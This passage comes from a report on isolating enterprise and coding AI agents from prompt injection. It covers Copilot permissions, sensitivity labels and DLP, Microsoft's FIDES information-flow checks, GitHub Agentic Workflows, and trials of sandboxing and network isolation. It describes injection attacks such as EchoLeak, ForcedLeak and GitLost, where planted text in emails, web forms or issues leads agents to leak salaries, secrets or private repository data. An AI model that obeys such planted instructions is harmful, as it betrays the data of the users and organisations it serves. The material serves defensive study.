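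Information-flow labels could offer a middle option between ignoring outside mail and trusting a detector. Copilot could read a customer's email, and software would then block any image whose address the model wrote after reading it. Microsoft listed FIDES, its own design of this kind, as research in July 2025. It has since offered information-flow control to developers but has apparently not announced it for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

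## What do permissions, sensitivity labels and loss-prevention rules protect in enterprise assistants?

Permissions, sensitivity labels and loss-prevention rules mostly stop employees from seeing colleagues' information without permission. An enterprise assistant normally won't show employees a file they couldn't open themselves, and administrators can keep the most sensitive material away from it. But if the assistant follows an instruction that an attacker planted in an email, it does so with the access of an employee who is allowed to open the files, so most of these rules don't stop the theft.

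### Permission inheritance

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Workspace both rely on permission inheritance, so the assistant can retrieve only what the signed-in user may open. Microsoft runs each Copilot prompt with the permissions of the person who wrote it, and Google says Gemini won't retrieve a document or email that the user can't open.

Suppose only the payroll staff can open a company's salary spreadsheet. If a salesperson asks Copilot what the engineers earn, Copilot's search leaves the spreadsheet out, so no wording of the question can get the model to reveal it. Software outside the model enforces this limit, so it counts as isolation.

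Suppose a stranger emails a payroll clerk an invoice containing a hidden instruction to find the salary spreadsheet and put its contents into a web address. When the clerk asks Copilot about the invoice, it can read the email because it is in the clerk's mailbox, and the spreadsheet because the clerk needs it for work. If the model follows the instruction, every permission check passes, as happened in EchoLeak. Permission inheritance still limits the damage, since the same email sent to the salesperson couldn't expose the salaries.

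Permissions are also often broader than anyone intended. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, gives the example of an analyst who can read a document library because someone gave a project group access three years ago. The library also holds confidential board papers, and Copilot summarizes them when the analyst asks about the latest quarter. The analyst could already open those papers but may not have known they were there. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering".

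Microsoft's customers store shared documents in SharePoint. According to Microsoft, administrators can restrict a SharePoint site to one group, which overrides earlier permissions and shared links. This restriction also helps against prompt injection, because a tricked assistant can reach fewer documents.

Permission inheritance works best when only one person reads the answer. Channel Agent, Microsoft's assistant for group channels in Teams, checks the permissions of the user who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it can summarize a file that some readers can't open. Microsoft warns the user about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

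### The right to copy

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that an organization attaches to a file or email. Microsoft customers manage these labels in Purview, the company's suite of data-protection tools. A label can also encrypt a file and set what each person may do with it.

Copilot can summarize an encrypted file only if the user has two usage rights, VIEW to open it and EXTRACT to copy text from it. If the user has only VIEW, Copilot can still link to the file. Microsoft applies the same requirement to Copilot Cowork. The requirement makes sense because a summary is a way of copying a document's contents.

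A "Highly Confidential" label may not stop Copilot from reading a file. If the label doesn't encrypt the file, there may be no usage rights for Copilot to check. If it does, Purview's default permission level includes EXTRACT, the right Copilot needs to use the file's contents. Bertram advises administrators to check a labeled file's actual rights before telling the legal department that Copilot can't read it.

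Some labels also don't reach Copilot. It doesn't recognize labels on Teams meetings and chats, and a label on a whole site doesn't carry over to the pages in it. Labels on outside data that Copilot reads through connectors are generally lost too. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from the active tab when the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the company has set up separate protection there.

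### What a loss-prevention rule can exclude

Withholding EXTRACT also stops people from copying text by hand. A company that wants to restrict only Copilot can use data-loss prevention (DLP), which consists of rules that detect sensitive data and block certain uses of it. Microsoft (2024) announced DLP for Copilot that November, and Microsoft made it generally available in July 2025. Apart from the newer setting for outside email, an administrator can write rules that do the following:

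- stop Copilot from reading files and emails with certain labels
- make Copilot refuse prompts that contain sensitive data, such as credit card numbers
- let Copilot answer such prompts but not use them to search the web

The rule for labeled files is a form of isolation, and it can stop an injection. If the salary spreadsheet has a Confidential label and the company excludes files with that label from Copilot, Copilot never reads the salaries, so the planted instruction can't make it leak them. But the payroll clerk can't use Copilot on the spreadsheet either.

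The rule is opt-in, requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licenses or an add-on, and works only if someone has labeled the file. It doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. Copilot may still cite a file it can't read, and a title such as "Layoffs in March" could reveal sensitive information.

Copilot used to look up a file's sensitivity label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, so the loss-prevention rule that blocks Copilot from processing labeled files did not cover copies on a user's laptop. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that from April the rule would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored.

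The data loss prevention (DLP) rules for prompts check only the text the user types. In December, DLP still didn't scan files that users upload with a prompt (Information security and compliance, *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, 2026). Similarly, if Copilot finds a card number in a file and a planted instruction tells it to search the web for that number, the rule restricting web searches presumably won't apply, because the user never typed the number.

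Microsoft plans to rely less on labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports that a rule due in January 2027 will keep Copilot Cowork from using files and emails that Purview has classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. This would protect files that people forgot to label, but only if Purview classifies them correctly.

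### Labels on what Copilot writes

When Copilot drafts a document from a Confidential file, it also labels the draft Confidential and applies the same protection settings. If Copilot uses several files, the draft gets the highest-priority label among them, which is usually the most restrictive.

Copilot in Word has done this since early 2024, according to Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*. Since July 2026, it has also applied to files that Copilot generates from a conversation. Kusenberg tested this with invented documents about a company acquisition. Copilot's report was labeled Highly Confidential, although Kusenberg had never opened the label menu.

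Inherited sensitivity labels help when an employee might forward a report without realizing what went into it. But Microsoft lets users replace an inherited label, or remove it if the company doesn't require one. In a chat, Copilot shows the highest-priority label from the data it used, which Microsoft describes as a way to educate the user. That label doesn't stop an answer from loading an image from an attacker's server.

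### When Copilot read confidential email anyway

On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled Confidential, although their data-loss-prevention (DLP) rules excluded that label. Microsoft acknowledged the fault in a service notice. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft as saying Copilot was "incorrectly" processing the messages.

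Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) attributes the exposure to a "code issue" that let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10, nearly three weeks after the first reports. The article points out that Microsoft could easily have tested the rule on Sent Items, since confidential messages end up there.

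According to *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, Microsoft replied that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorized to see. That is plausible, since people can normally read their own drafts and sent mail. But customers had written these rules to keep Copilot away from material the user was allowed to read. While the rules weren't working, Copilot could have followed a planted instruction to reach confidential messages that a customer thought it had excluded.

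The failure was an ordinary programming error that occurred without anyone manipulating a model. Such errors are easier to correct than a model's judgment, but customers noticed this one before Microsoft acknowledged it.

### Google's equivalents

Google uses a similar test for Gemini. Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files* explains that Gemini can't read a file on behalf of a user if an administrator's rule blocks that user from these actions. The administrator can apply the rule to everyone or only to people who can't edit the file, in which case Gemini can still read it for editors.

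Google's customers can also have software find sensitive files, label them and apply these restrictions. This saves employees from labeling every file by hand, but Gemini can still access any file that the software misses.

Google also applies DLP when text leaves Gemini. If a user inserts Gemini's output into an email or a Drive document, Google checks it against the company's existing rules. In the payroll example, such a rule might catch salary data inserted into an email. It wouldn't necessarily catch the same data in a web address, though Gemini's separate block on external images should close that route.

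In the browser, Chrome Enterprise Premium applies a company's DLP rules to agents as well as people. According to Berschadski, it inspects data in real time as an agent moves it, and an agent can access or export only what its user is authorized to. Rafa (2026), in *Configure Chrome Enterprise Premium DLP Templates*, says the rules can scan for sensitive data when someone opens, uploads, downloads, pastes or transfers content, covering up to 10 MB of text in a file.

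This addresses a gap, because the same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent from reading one site and typing into another. A DLP rule still has to recognize the data, though. It can look for the pattern of a card number, but it might miss a confidential contract that the agent describes in other words, or text that an attacker tells the agent to encode first. Berschadski gives no results from tests of these rules against prompt injection.

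### ForcedLeak

A 2025 attack on Salesforce shows why a company also needs to control where data can go. The security company Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on July 28, 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected companies using Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns the answers in a website form into sales records.

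A stranger could use a public form to plant instructions in a sales record that an employee's agent would later read. The agent could then send customer data to the attacker. Permission inheritance offered little protection, because a salesperson's agent needs to read both new sales records and existing customers' details.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce fixed the flaw by enforcing its list of trusted web addresses, a form of egress control, and by securing an expired domain that attackers could have used. Enforcement began on September 8, according to Salesforce Ben. The expired domain was presumably a problem because Salesforce's software still trusted it. If so, a list like this has to be maintained as domains change hands.

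Noma's Alon Tron told Dataconomy that the patches worked but the underlying problem remained, and that Salesforce was developing more robust prompt filters. Better filters would help, but the list of trusted addresses gives a stronger guarantee.

### How this differs from information-flow control

Purview's labels look a lot like those in information-flow control, which also records who may read each piece of data. The main difference is that most enterprise controls make one check, either when data enters the assistant or when it leaves, while information-flow control carries the labels through everything in between and checks them before each action.

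| Control | What software checks | When | Effect on a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission inheritance | Whether the user may open the item | When the assistant retrieves it | Limits a theft to what the user can open |
| EXTRACT right in Copilot | Whether the user may copy the text | Before Copilot summarizes it | Protects the files it covers |
| DLP for labeled files in Copilot | The item's sensitivity label | Before Copilot reads it | Protects the files it covers |
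| Google's DLP for Gemini's output | The text itself | When it enters an email or document | Stops data the rule recognizes |
| Chrome Enterprise's DLP | The text itself | When the agent moves it | Stops data the rule recognizes |
| Agentforce's trusted addresses | The destination | When the agent contacts it | Stops leaks to other addresses |
| Information-flow control | The trust and permitted readers of all the data used | Before each action | Stops actions the policy forbids |

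Purview's label inheritance comes closest, because the label follows the data into a new file. But it applies to the finished file and doesn't restrict what the agent does while working. In the payroll example, Copilot could put the salaries into a web address and then correctly label its summary of them Confidential.

Sensitivity labels also describe only how secret something is. The stranger's invoice isn't secret, so there is no reason to give it a restrictive label, even though it is the most dangerous item in the mailbox. Information-flow control would mark it as untrusted.

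The closest thing to a label for outside content is the opt-in rule that excludes outside email. Microsoft already has much of the information it would need to limit what Copilot does after reading something, since Purview records which files are confidential and the email rule identifies mail from outsiders. But it uses both mainly to decide what Copilot may read.

### Why companies accepted these controls

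Companies could adopt these controls easily because they already had most of them. The EXTRACT right comes from Windows Server's rights management, which long predates Copilot. Many companies had also spent years deciding who may open which files, and the assistants apply those decisions automatically. Slides on the website of Promevo, a Google reseller, describe Gemini as "an extension of the user" that requires no extra access management. The slides also include a question about whether the customer already shares too many files.

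The administrators who already manage compliance and security in Purview can write DLP rules for Copilot and turn on Microsoft's ready-made policies with one click. Information-flow control takes more new work. For example, to connect a new tool server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone has to write a labeling function for each tool and then write or choose a policy for it.

Enterprise controls also address a problem that managers already understand, such as an employee asking Copilot about a colleague's pay. Companies may also have legal duties to protect personal data. In one of Microsoft's examples, a company excludes files with certain labels partly to keep data covered by European privacy law out of Copilot's summaries. A planted instruction is harder to picture, and the user may see no sign of it.

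It is less clear how many companies have added controls beyond their existing permissions. In February 2026, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros counted 15 million paid Copilot seats and urged every organization with them to use data loss prevention (DLP) for Copilot, which suggests that many hadn't yet set it up.

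## Which products have shipped information-flow control?

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside software projects, appears to be the only finished product that applies information-flow labels by default. It uses the labels mainly to decide whose text the agent may read. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has also released a fuller design called FIDES, but only as an experimental option. No company appears to have released a complete CaMeL-style agent for everyday use.

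### How FIDES combines and checks labels

FIDES began as a research design at Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data the same kind of label that SPIDES uses for web pages, with an integrity value *I* and a set of permitted readers *R*. When the agent makes something new from two sources, the result gets this label:

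(*I₁*, *R₁*) ⊔ (*I₂*, *R₂*) = (*I₁* ⊔ *I₂*, *R₁* ∩ *R₂*)

The ⊔ operator combines two labels into one at least as strict as either. If either source is untrusted, so is the result, and only people allowed to read both sources may read the result.

Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against two rules:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
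- Data may go to a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel is in *R*.

With only the second rule, planted text could still make the agent delete a file, but the agent couldn't send private data to the wrong people. With only the first rule, the agent could send private data to an outsider, but only when no attacker's text had influenced it. Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended such a transfer, though it could also be the model's mistake.

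FIDES can set separate requirements for each part of an action. For example, a rule for sending messages can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. Under that rule, the agent can send the user's manager a summary of strangers' emails, but it can't send anything to an address taken from those emails.

Like SPIDES, FIDES hides any text that would make the context's label stricter behind a placeholder. This hides less than the dual-LLM pattern, so the model can still read the trusted parts of a result. The model can pass the hidden text to a tool, reveal it, which makes the label stricter, or query a quarantined model about it.

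Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their text.
2. The agent asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The agent reads the answer. If it is yes, the agent asks the quarantined model to extract the details.
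4. The agent passes those details to the calendar tool without reading them.

The answer in the second step is untrusted, but a policy can accept it because a single yes or no is too short to contain a planted command. An attacker can still control the answer, and so could add an unwanted meeting to the calendar.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. But the researchers labeled a field untrusted only if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the test couldn't show what happens when someone labels a dangerous field as trusted.

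In one of the banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change the account password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because the amounts were labeled as trusted. Outside the benchmark, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a real bank assistant would need more cautious labels.

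The checks also blocked legitimate work. With the benchmark's four environments weighted equally, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of its tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

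FIDES restricts where the agent sends data, but an attacker who sees which tools the agent calls might still learn a little about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

### Agent Framework and the bug report

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build their own agents. FIDES comes with version 1.3.0 and later, but Microsoft marks it experimental. The documentation describes adding it to an agent as "a single opt-in", so an agent built with the toolkit uses FIDES only if its developer turned it on.

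Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains the release using the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. The agent can read and write the project's files and post public comments. A stranger files a report about a build error on a Mac. Below the error message, the stranger claims that the user has authorized access to the project's secrets and tells the agent to post the contents of `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, as a reply.

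1. The agent reads the report, which has the labels "untrusted" and "public". The context is now untrusted.
2. The planted text fools the model, which asks to read `.env`. FIDES allows this, because reading the file doesn't send it anywhere.
3. The contents of the file have the label "private", so the context is now both untrusted and private.
4. The model tries to post the contents. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the call before it runs.

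If the planted text had instead told the agent to overwrite a file, FIDES would have blocked that too, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted input. This release defines confidentiality by level (public, private, or a stricter level for personal identity data) rather than by a list of readers. The highest level in the context applies.

The passwords stay safe unless a person overrides the block, even though the attacker fooled the model. Microsoft's setup turns a blocked call into an approval request that names the tool and the label responsible. The attacker may still be able to get a misleading comment posted if it contains nothing private. Microsoft's introduction to the example describes a stricter rule, under which any untrusted text would block a comment, but the agent could then never answer a stranger's report without approval.

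For this example, Microsoft turned off the default setting that hides untrusted text. That setting keeps the planted text away from the main model, but it requires extra model calls and makes the agent work from summaries.

Microsoft lists several limits. A tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which can remove the protection without warning, and Microsoft is considering the opposite default. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. The user can allow or refuse a blocked call but doesn't see all the labels that led to the block.

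False data can still mislead an agent that ignores planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that faking a maintainer's name on a comment can make coding agents run malicious commands.

### Copilot CLI and GitHub's MCP server

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has its own experimental version of FIDES. Users must turn it on by setting the `FIDES_IFC` flag at startup. Copilot CLI then keeps one label for the whole context and updates it after each tool result. According to Microsoft, it so far enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub.

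The server supplies the labels only if the agent's software requests them with a special header. It marks material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. The labels don't block anything by themselves, so an agent that doesn't check them gets no protection.

Microsoft designed this version partly in response to an attack researchers demonstrated about a year earlier. The attacker opens an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could post the private information as a public comment. With FIDES on, an agent whose context is both untrusted and private can't post to a public repository. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without asking the user.

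In October 2026, GitHub made local sandboxing generally available in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and some VS Code sessions (GitHub, 2026). A company can require the sandbox and set rules that its developers can't weaken. GitHub has apparently not announced a general release of the information-flow checks.

### The mailbox

Lists of permitted readers are more useful for email than a choice between public and private. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has also written to Alex and is curious about the numbers, but isn't authorized to see them yet.

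Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes gets this list of permitted readers:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent can show Alex a draft reply but can't send it to Marco without approval. Here the rule prevents an ordinary mistake that a helpful model might make when someone asks about sales, with no attacker involved. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send Marco the reply without approval.

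Because Priya isn't in the set {Alex} either, the agent would also need approval to answer her, even if the reply said nothing about Marco's email. Handling each email in a separate run would avoid this, but then the agent couldn't use one email to help answer another.

Microsoft published an open-source prototype gateway for trying out information-flow rules. It adds labels to existing MCP servers and supports selected tools for Microsoft's workplace services. One sample policy controls messages to a Teams channel. The gateway looks up the channel's members and lets the message through if nothing untrusted influenced the agent, or if every member may already read the content. Otherwise it asks the user whether to send it and lists the people who would gain access. This is a much better question than whether to allow a tool call, because the user probably knows whether a colleague should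 see the sales figures, for example.

Writing labels and policies for every tool takes work, so Microsoft also suggests using the descriptions that MCP tools can already carry. For example, a tool that only reads data from a closed system could always run, while one that can destroy data might always need approval. A label can also be a cautious guess, such as "untrusted" for everything from the open web. This approach relies on developers to describe their tools accurately.

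### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a software project's maintainers describe a recurring job, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation, in plain English. A coding agent then does the job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The feature reached general availability on October 28, 2026, after a technical preview in February and a public preview in June (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). It is available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

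Its information-flow control is a filter on what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that each item gets an integrity level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. These are the main levels for public repositories:

| Level | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that are already part of the project's main code |
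| Approved | Issues and comments from the project's owners, members and collaborators |
| Unapproved | Issues and comments from other contributors |
| None | Issues and comments from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Anything from users the maintainers have blocked |

The maintainer sets a minimum level, and a gateway removes any content below that level before passing the rest to the model. The gateway's label comparison doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so GitHub can later add other services, such as Slack, by writing labeling code for each. GitHub Next describes FIDES as a similar approach.

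If the maintainer of a public repository doesn't choose a minimum level, GitHub sets it to "approved". GitHub applies no filter to private and internal repositories by default.

The default would keep the malicious bug report in Microsoft's example away from the agent, because a stranger wrote it. But it would also hide genuine bug reports from strangers, which many projects want an agent to sort. GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level for community triage, but that still excludes people with no history in the project. Someone who wants the agent to read everything has to set the minimum to "none", which also lets in content from any attacker the maintainers haven't already blocked.

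If the workflow allows it, a maintainer can also raise a single report to the approved level by adding a chosen tag, such as "human-reviewed". This is a sensible compromise for a small project, but a busy one may receive more reports than anyone can read, which is a common reason to want the agent. A maintainer who approves a report without reading it closely could also let planted text through.

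The filter is much like the Microsoft 365 setting that keeps outside email away from Copilot, but the filter has finer levels and is on by default for public projects. Neither control tracks how the agent uses the text it does read.

Agentic Workflows relies on other limits for that. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take over a container and use it to do anything its privileges allow. When GitHub (2026) opened the public preview, the agent ran with read-only permissions by default, inside a container behind a firewall. The agent can propose changes, such as comments or new code, but a separate job scans them for threats and another applies them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the design also keeps secrets away from agents. These limits are fairly strong, but InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls*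 (2026) notes that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so a maintainer can configure a workflow that bypasses them.

The design is weaker at protecting confidentiality. GitHub Next says the system labels and tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop the agent from sending it to the wrong place. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a flaw that let an outsider extract private repository data by posting one crafted issue in a public repository (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). Rules like Copilot CLI's, which blocks public posts from a context that is both untrusted and private, are meant to stop this kind of leak.

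By default, a workflow can't read other repositories. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the maintainer has to supply an access token that covers them, so GitLost presumably threatened only workflows with such access. Rojas reports that the October release also added "enclaves" to prevent leaks between repositories, but doesn't say whether they enforce the confidentiality labels.

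### Is it still true that nobody ships CaMeL?

During 2026, security writers often said that no mainstream product used a design like CaMeL. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists and that no mainstream agent has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. McKerchar's examples of such agents are Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

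The Microsoft and GitHub releases bear on this claim in different ways:

| Release | Status | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Experimental and opt-in | Integrity and confidentiality rules before each tool call |
| FIDES in Copilot CLI | Experimental, behind a flag | Rules for selected GitHub tools |
| Labels in GitHub's MCP server | On request | Nothing without an agent that checks them |
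| Microsoft's MCP gateway | Open-source prototype | Rules for tools that someone has configured |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Generally available, with the filter on by default for public repositories | A minimum trust level for what the agent reads |

McKerchar is still right that nobody has released a production version of CaMeL. In CaMeL, a model writes the whole program before anything reads untrusted data, and none of these releases works that way. Leaving this out may be reasonable, since FIDES can handle tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says.

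The broader claim about mainstream agents now needs qualifying. McKerchar describes CaMeL as a design in which the model proposes actions and a fixed policy engine determines whether they run. By that description, Copilot CLI has a partial version behind its flag. Agent Framework comes closer because it also includes a quarantined model, which is on by default once developers enable FIDES. But Agent Framework is a toolkit, and its release doesn't show that anyone has put a FIDES-protected agent into production.

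McKerchar's description is still accurate for most users. Copilot CLI runs no information-flow checks by default, and Microsoft 365 Copilot apparently still has none. Agentic Workflows does protect users by default, but it does so by hiding strangers' text, which is much simpler than letting an agent use that text safely.

All five releases also come from Microsoft and GitHub. Microsoft plans to propose its labels and policies as an addition to MCP, which many vendors' agents use to connect to other services. If the MCP community accepts the proposal, other companies' agents could read the same labels, though each company would still have to build the checks and decide whether to turn them on.

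## How common is isolation across the market, and what does it cost when measured?

Most vendors document no isolation for their agents, and most coding agents leave network access open by default. In the largest set of trials so far, turning on a protection reduced usefulness by 0 to 34 percentage points, depending mainly on whether the task needed the capability the protection removed.

### What vendors document

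*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what was publicly known on December 31, 2025, about 30 widely used products: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Nine of the 30 had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, seven had documented defenses against prompt injection, and five had a watch mode for following critical actions live. Another nine had no documented guardrails.

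Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that a customer could set up, but no sandboxing or other containment. This is less worrying for the many agents that update business records through connectors and run little code that a sandbox could contain. Staufer and colleagues say that HubSpot's agents work in "a natural sandbox" because they act mainly on internal databases. But a tricked agent could still corrupt those databases, which is much of what a business would worry about.

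These figures reflect documentation, because Staufer and colleagues read public material and tried some demos but didn't test how the agents behave. They wrote "None" when they had confirmed that a protection was absent and "None found" when they had found no information. The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry has "None found" for both guardrails and sandboxing, although Microsoft (2025) had publicly described measures to stop attackers from hijacking its agents. Staufer and colleagues also asked every developer to correct its entry, but they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

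The count can also overstate how often isolation is used. For example, the entry for Claude Code lists its sandbox, which is off by default. The Index is also already out of date, since OpenAI has discontinued two of the 30 products it covers, ChatGPT agent and Atlas.

### Forty coding agents

The Index excludes agents that only write code. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) surveyed 40 coding agents as they stood at the end of August 2026, using their documentation and, for 27 of them, their source code.

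Two researchers and three language models independently rated each agent on ten mechanisms: automatic approval, network isolation, lists of allowed commands, lists of forbidden commands, permissions for MCP tools, filters for planted instructions, limits on file paths, read-only mode, audit logs and project trust, which controls whether the agent loads a project's own settings and instructions. The ratings match this report's grades of adoption fairly closely and distinguish between mechanisms that are opt-in, on by default and impossible to turn off.

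The raters confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 combinations of agent and mechanism, found it absent in 83, and could not determine its status in 112. Among the confirmed mechanisms, 109 were opt-in and 96 were on by default, including 32 that users could not switch off.

These totals include two mechanisms that are not protections. Automatic approval removes a protection, so the 26 of 30 agents that offer it but leave it off by default have chosen the safer setting. Audit logs only record what happened. Excluding both mechanisms, 81 of the 153 confirmed combinations were opt-in, still about half.

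Network isolation here means either blocking outside connections or limiting them to approved domains. These are the ratings that at least three of the five raters gave:

| Network isolation | Number | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Always enforced | 0 | None |
| On by default, can be turned off | 4 | Codex CLI, Cursor, Open Interpreter, Zed |
| Opt-in | 11 | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Google Antigravity, gptme, Factory Droid, Kilo Code, Qwen Code, Tencent CodeBuddy, Trae, Windsurf |
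| Absent | 16 | Aider, Bolt.new, Cline, Codebuff, Continue, DeepSeek Harness, Goose, Kimi Code CLI, OpenCode, Pi, Plandex, Refact.ai, Roo Code, SWE-agent, Tabby, Warp |
| Unknown | 8 | Amp, Augment Code, Devin, Google Jules, JetBrains Junie, Kiro, PearAI, Void |

The raters disagreed about the remaining agent, OpenHands. Even if it and all eight unknowns isolated the network by default, the total would be only 13 of 40.

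Some of the agents whose isolation is unknown probably have it. Devin and Jules run on their vendors' machines, which could have strict network rules that outsiders cannot confirm. The raters could not determine 53% of the ratings for closed-source agents, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

Limits on file paths are more common, and at least 14 agents apply them by default. This is probably because they interfere less with the agent's work. A coding agent seldom needs to change files outside the project, but it often needs to download something.

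### How the trials worked

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the mechanisms, leaving out audit logs, in six agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They wrote or adapted 23 programming tasks and ran each ten times in every combination of agent and setting, 2,500 runs in total. Where an agent allowed it, they compared runs of the same task with the mechanism on and off, keeping other security settings fixed.

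The user's request was always legitimate, and the attack was in something the agent came across while working. In one task, the user asked the agent to fix a program that retries failed jobs. The project's maintenance notes presented deleting the whole job queue as a necessary step, and its release notes included a request for secret build tokens. Software outside the agent's workspace checked for nine outcomes the user wanted and five the attacker wanted.

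The results are shares of these checks, so an agent that does most of what the user asked but misses one step still scores well on usefulness.

| Mechanism | Attack success when off | Attack success when on | Change in usefulness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 |
| Project trust | 75.3% | 40.3% | −20.0 |
| Filter for planted instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% | −1.9 |
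| Allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | −1.5 |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | +0.3 |
| MCP tool permissions | 82.2% | 54.2% | +0.5 |
| Forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | +5.2 |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | +18.3 |

Each mechanism was tested on its own two to four tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the mechanisms. For example, the forbidden-command list was tested on two tasks, and in one of them no attack succeeded whether the list was on or off, so the whole effect comes from the other task. Running a task ten times also gives more information about that task than about programming in general.

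All six agents ran on the same model, GLM-5.2, which makes them easier to compare. But Claude Code and Codex normally use models that their makers have trained to resist injections, so the attack success rates don't describe those products as most people use them.

### When the work needs the same capability

Among the mechanisms with a substantial cost, network isolation gave the strongest protection. In the two tasks that tested it, the attacker had altered the project so that a routine step, such as installing a package, also sent data to an outside server. With the network open, every run of Codex CLI and Claude Code sent the data. Better model training would probably help little, because the package's script sends the data automatically.

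The usefulness score fell from 90.9% to 66.4%. Nearly all of the loss came from checks that required the network, where the agents' passes fell from 163 of 180 to 2. On checks that could be done locally, passes fell from 437 of 480 to 436.

The average loss of 24.5 points is therefore misleading as a general estimate of the effect of network isolation, because it mostly reflects the share of checks that Zhu and colleagues made dependent on the network. Every run included at least one such check, so at most 2 of the 120 isolated runs could have done everything the user asked. A developer who needed the package would call the others failures, but the results suggest almost no loss for a developer whose task is entirely local.

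The result also reflects a strict setting. In the run that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, Claude Code's network rules blocked the package registry. An allowlist that included the registry, as Cursor's does by default, would probably have let the package install while still stopping its script from contacting an unlisted server. Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with such an allowlist, which is unfortunate because many developers would choose one over a complete block.

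Restricting the network also made the agents process 42% more input tokens, presumably because they kept looking for other ways to finish the job. Qwen Code processed about six times as many as it did without the restriction. These totals include cached tokens, which are usually billed at a lower rate, so the cost may not rise as much.

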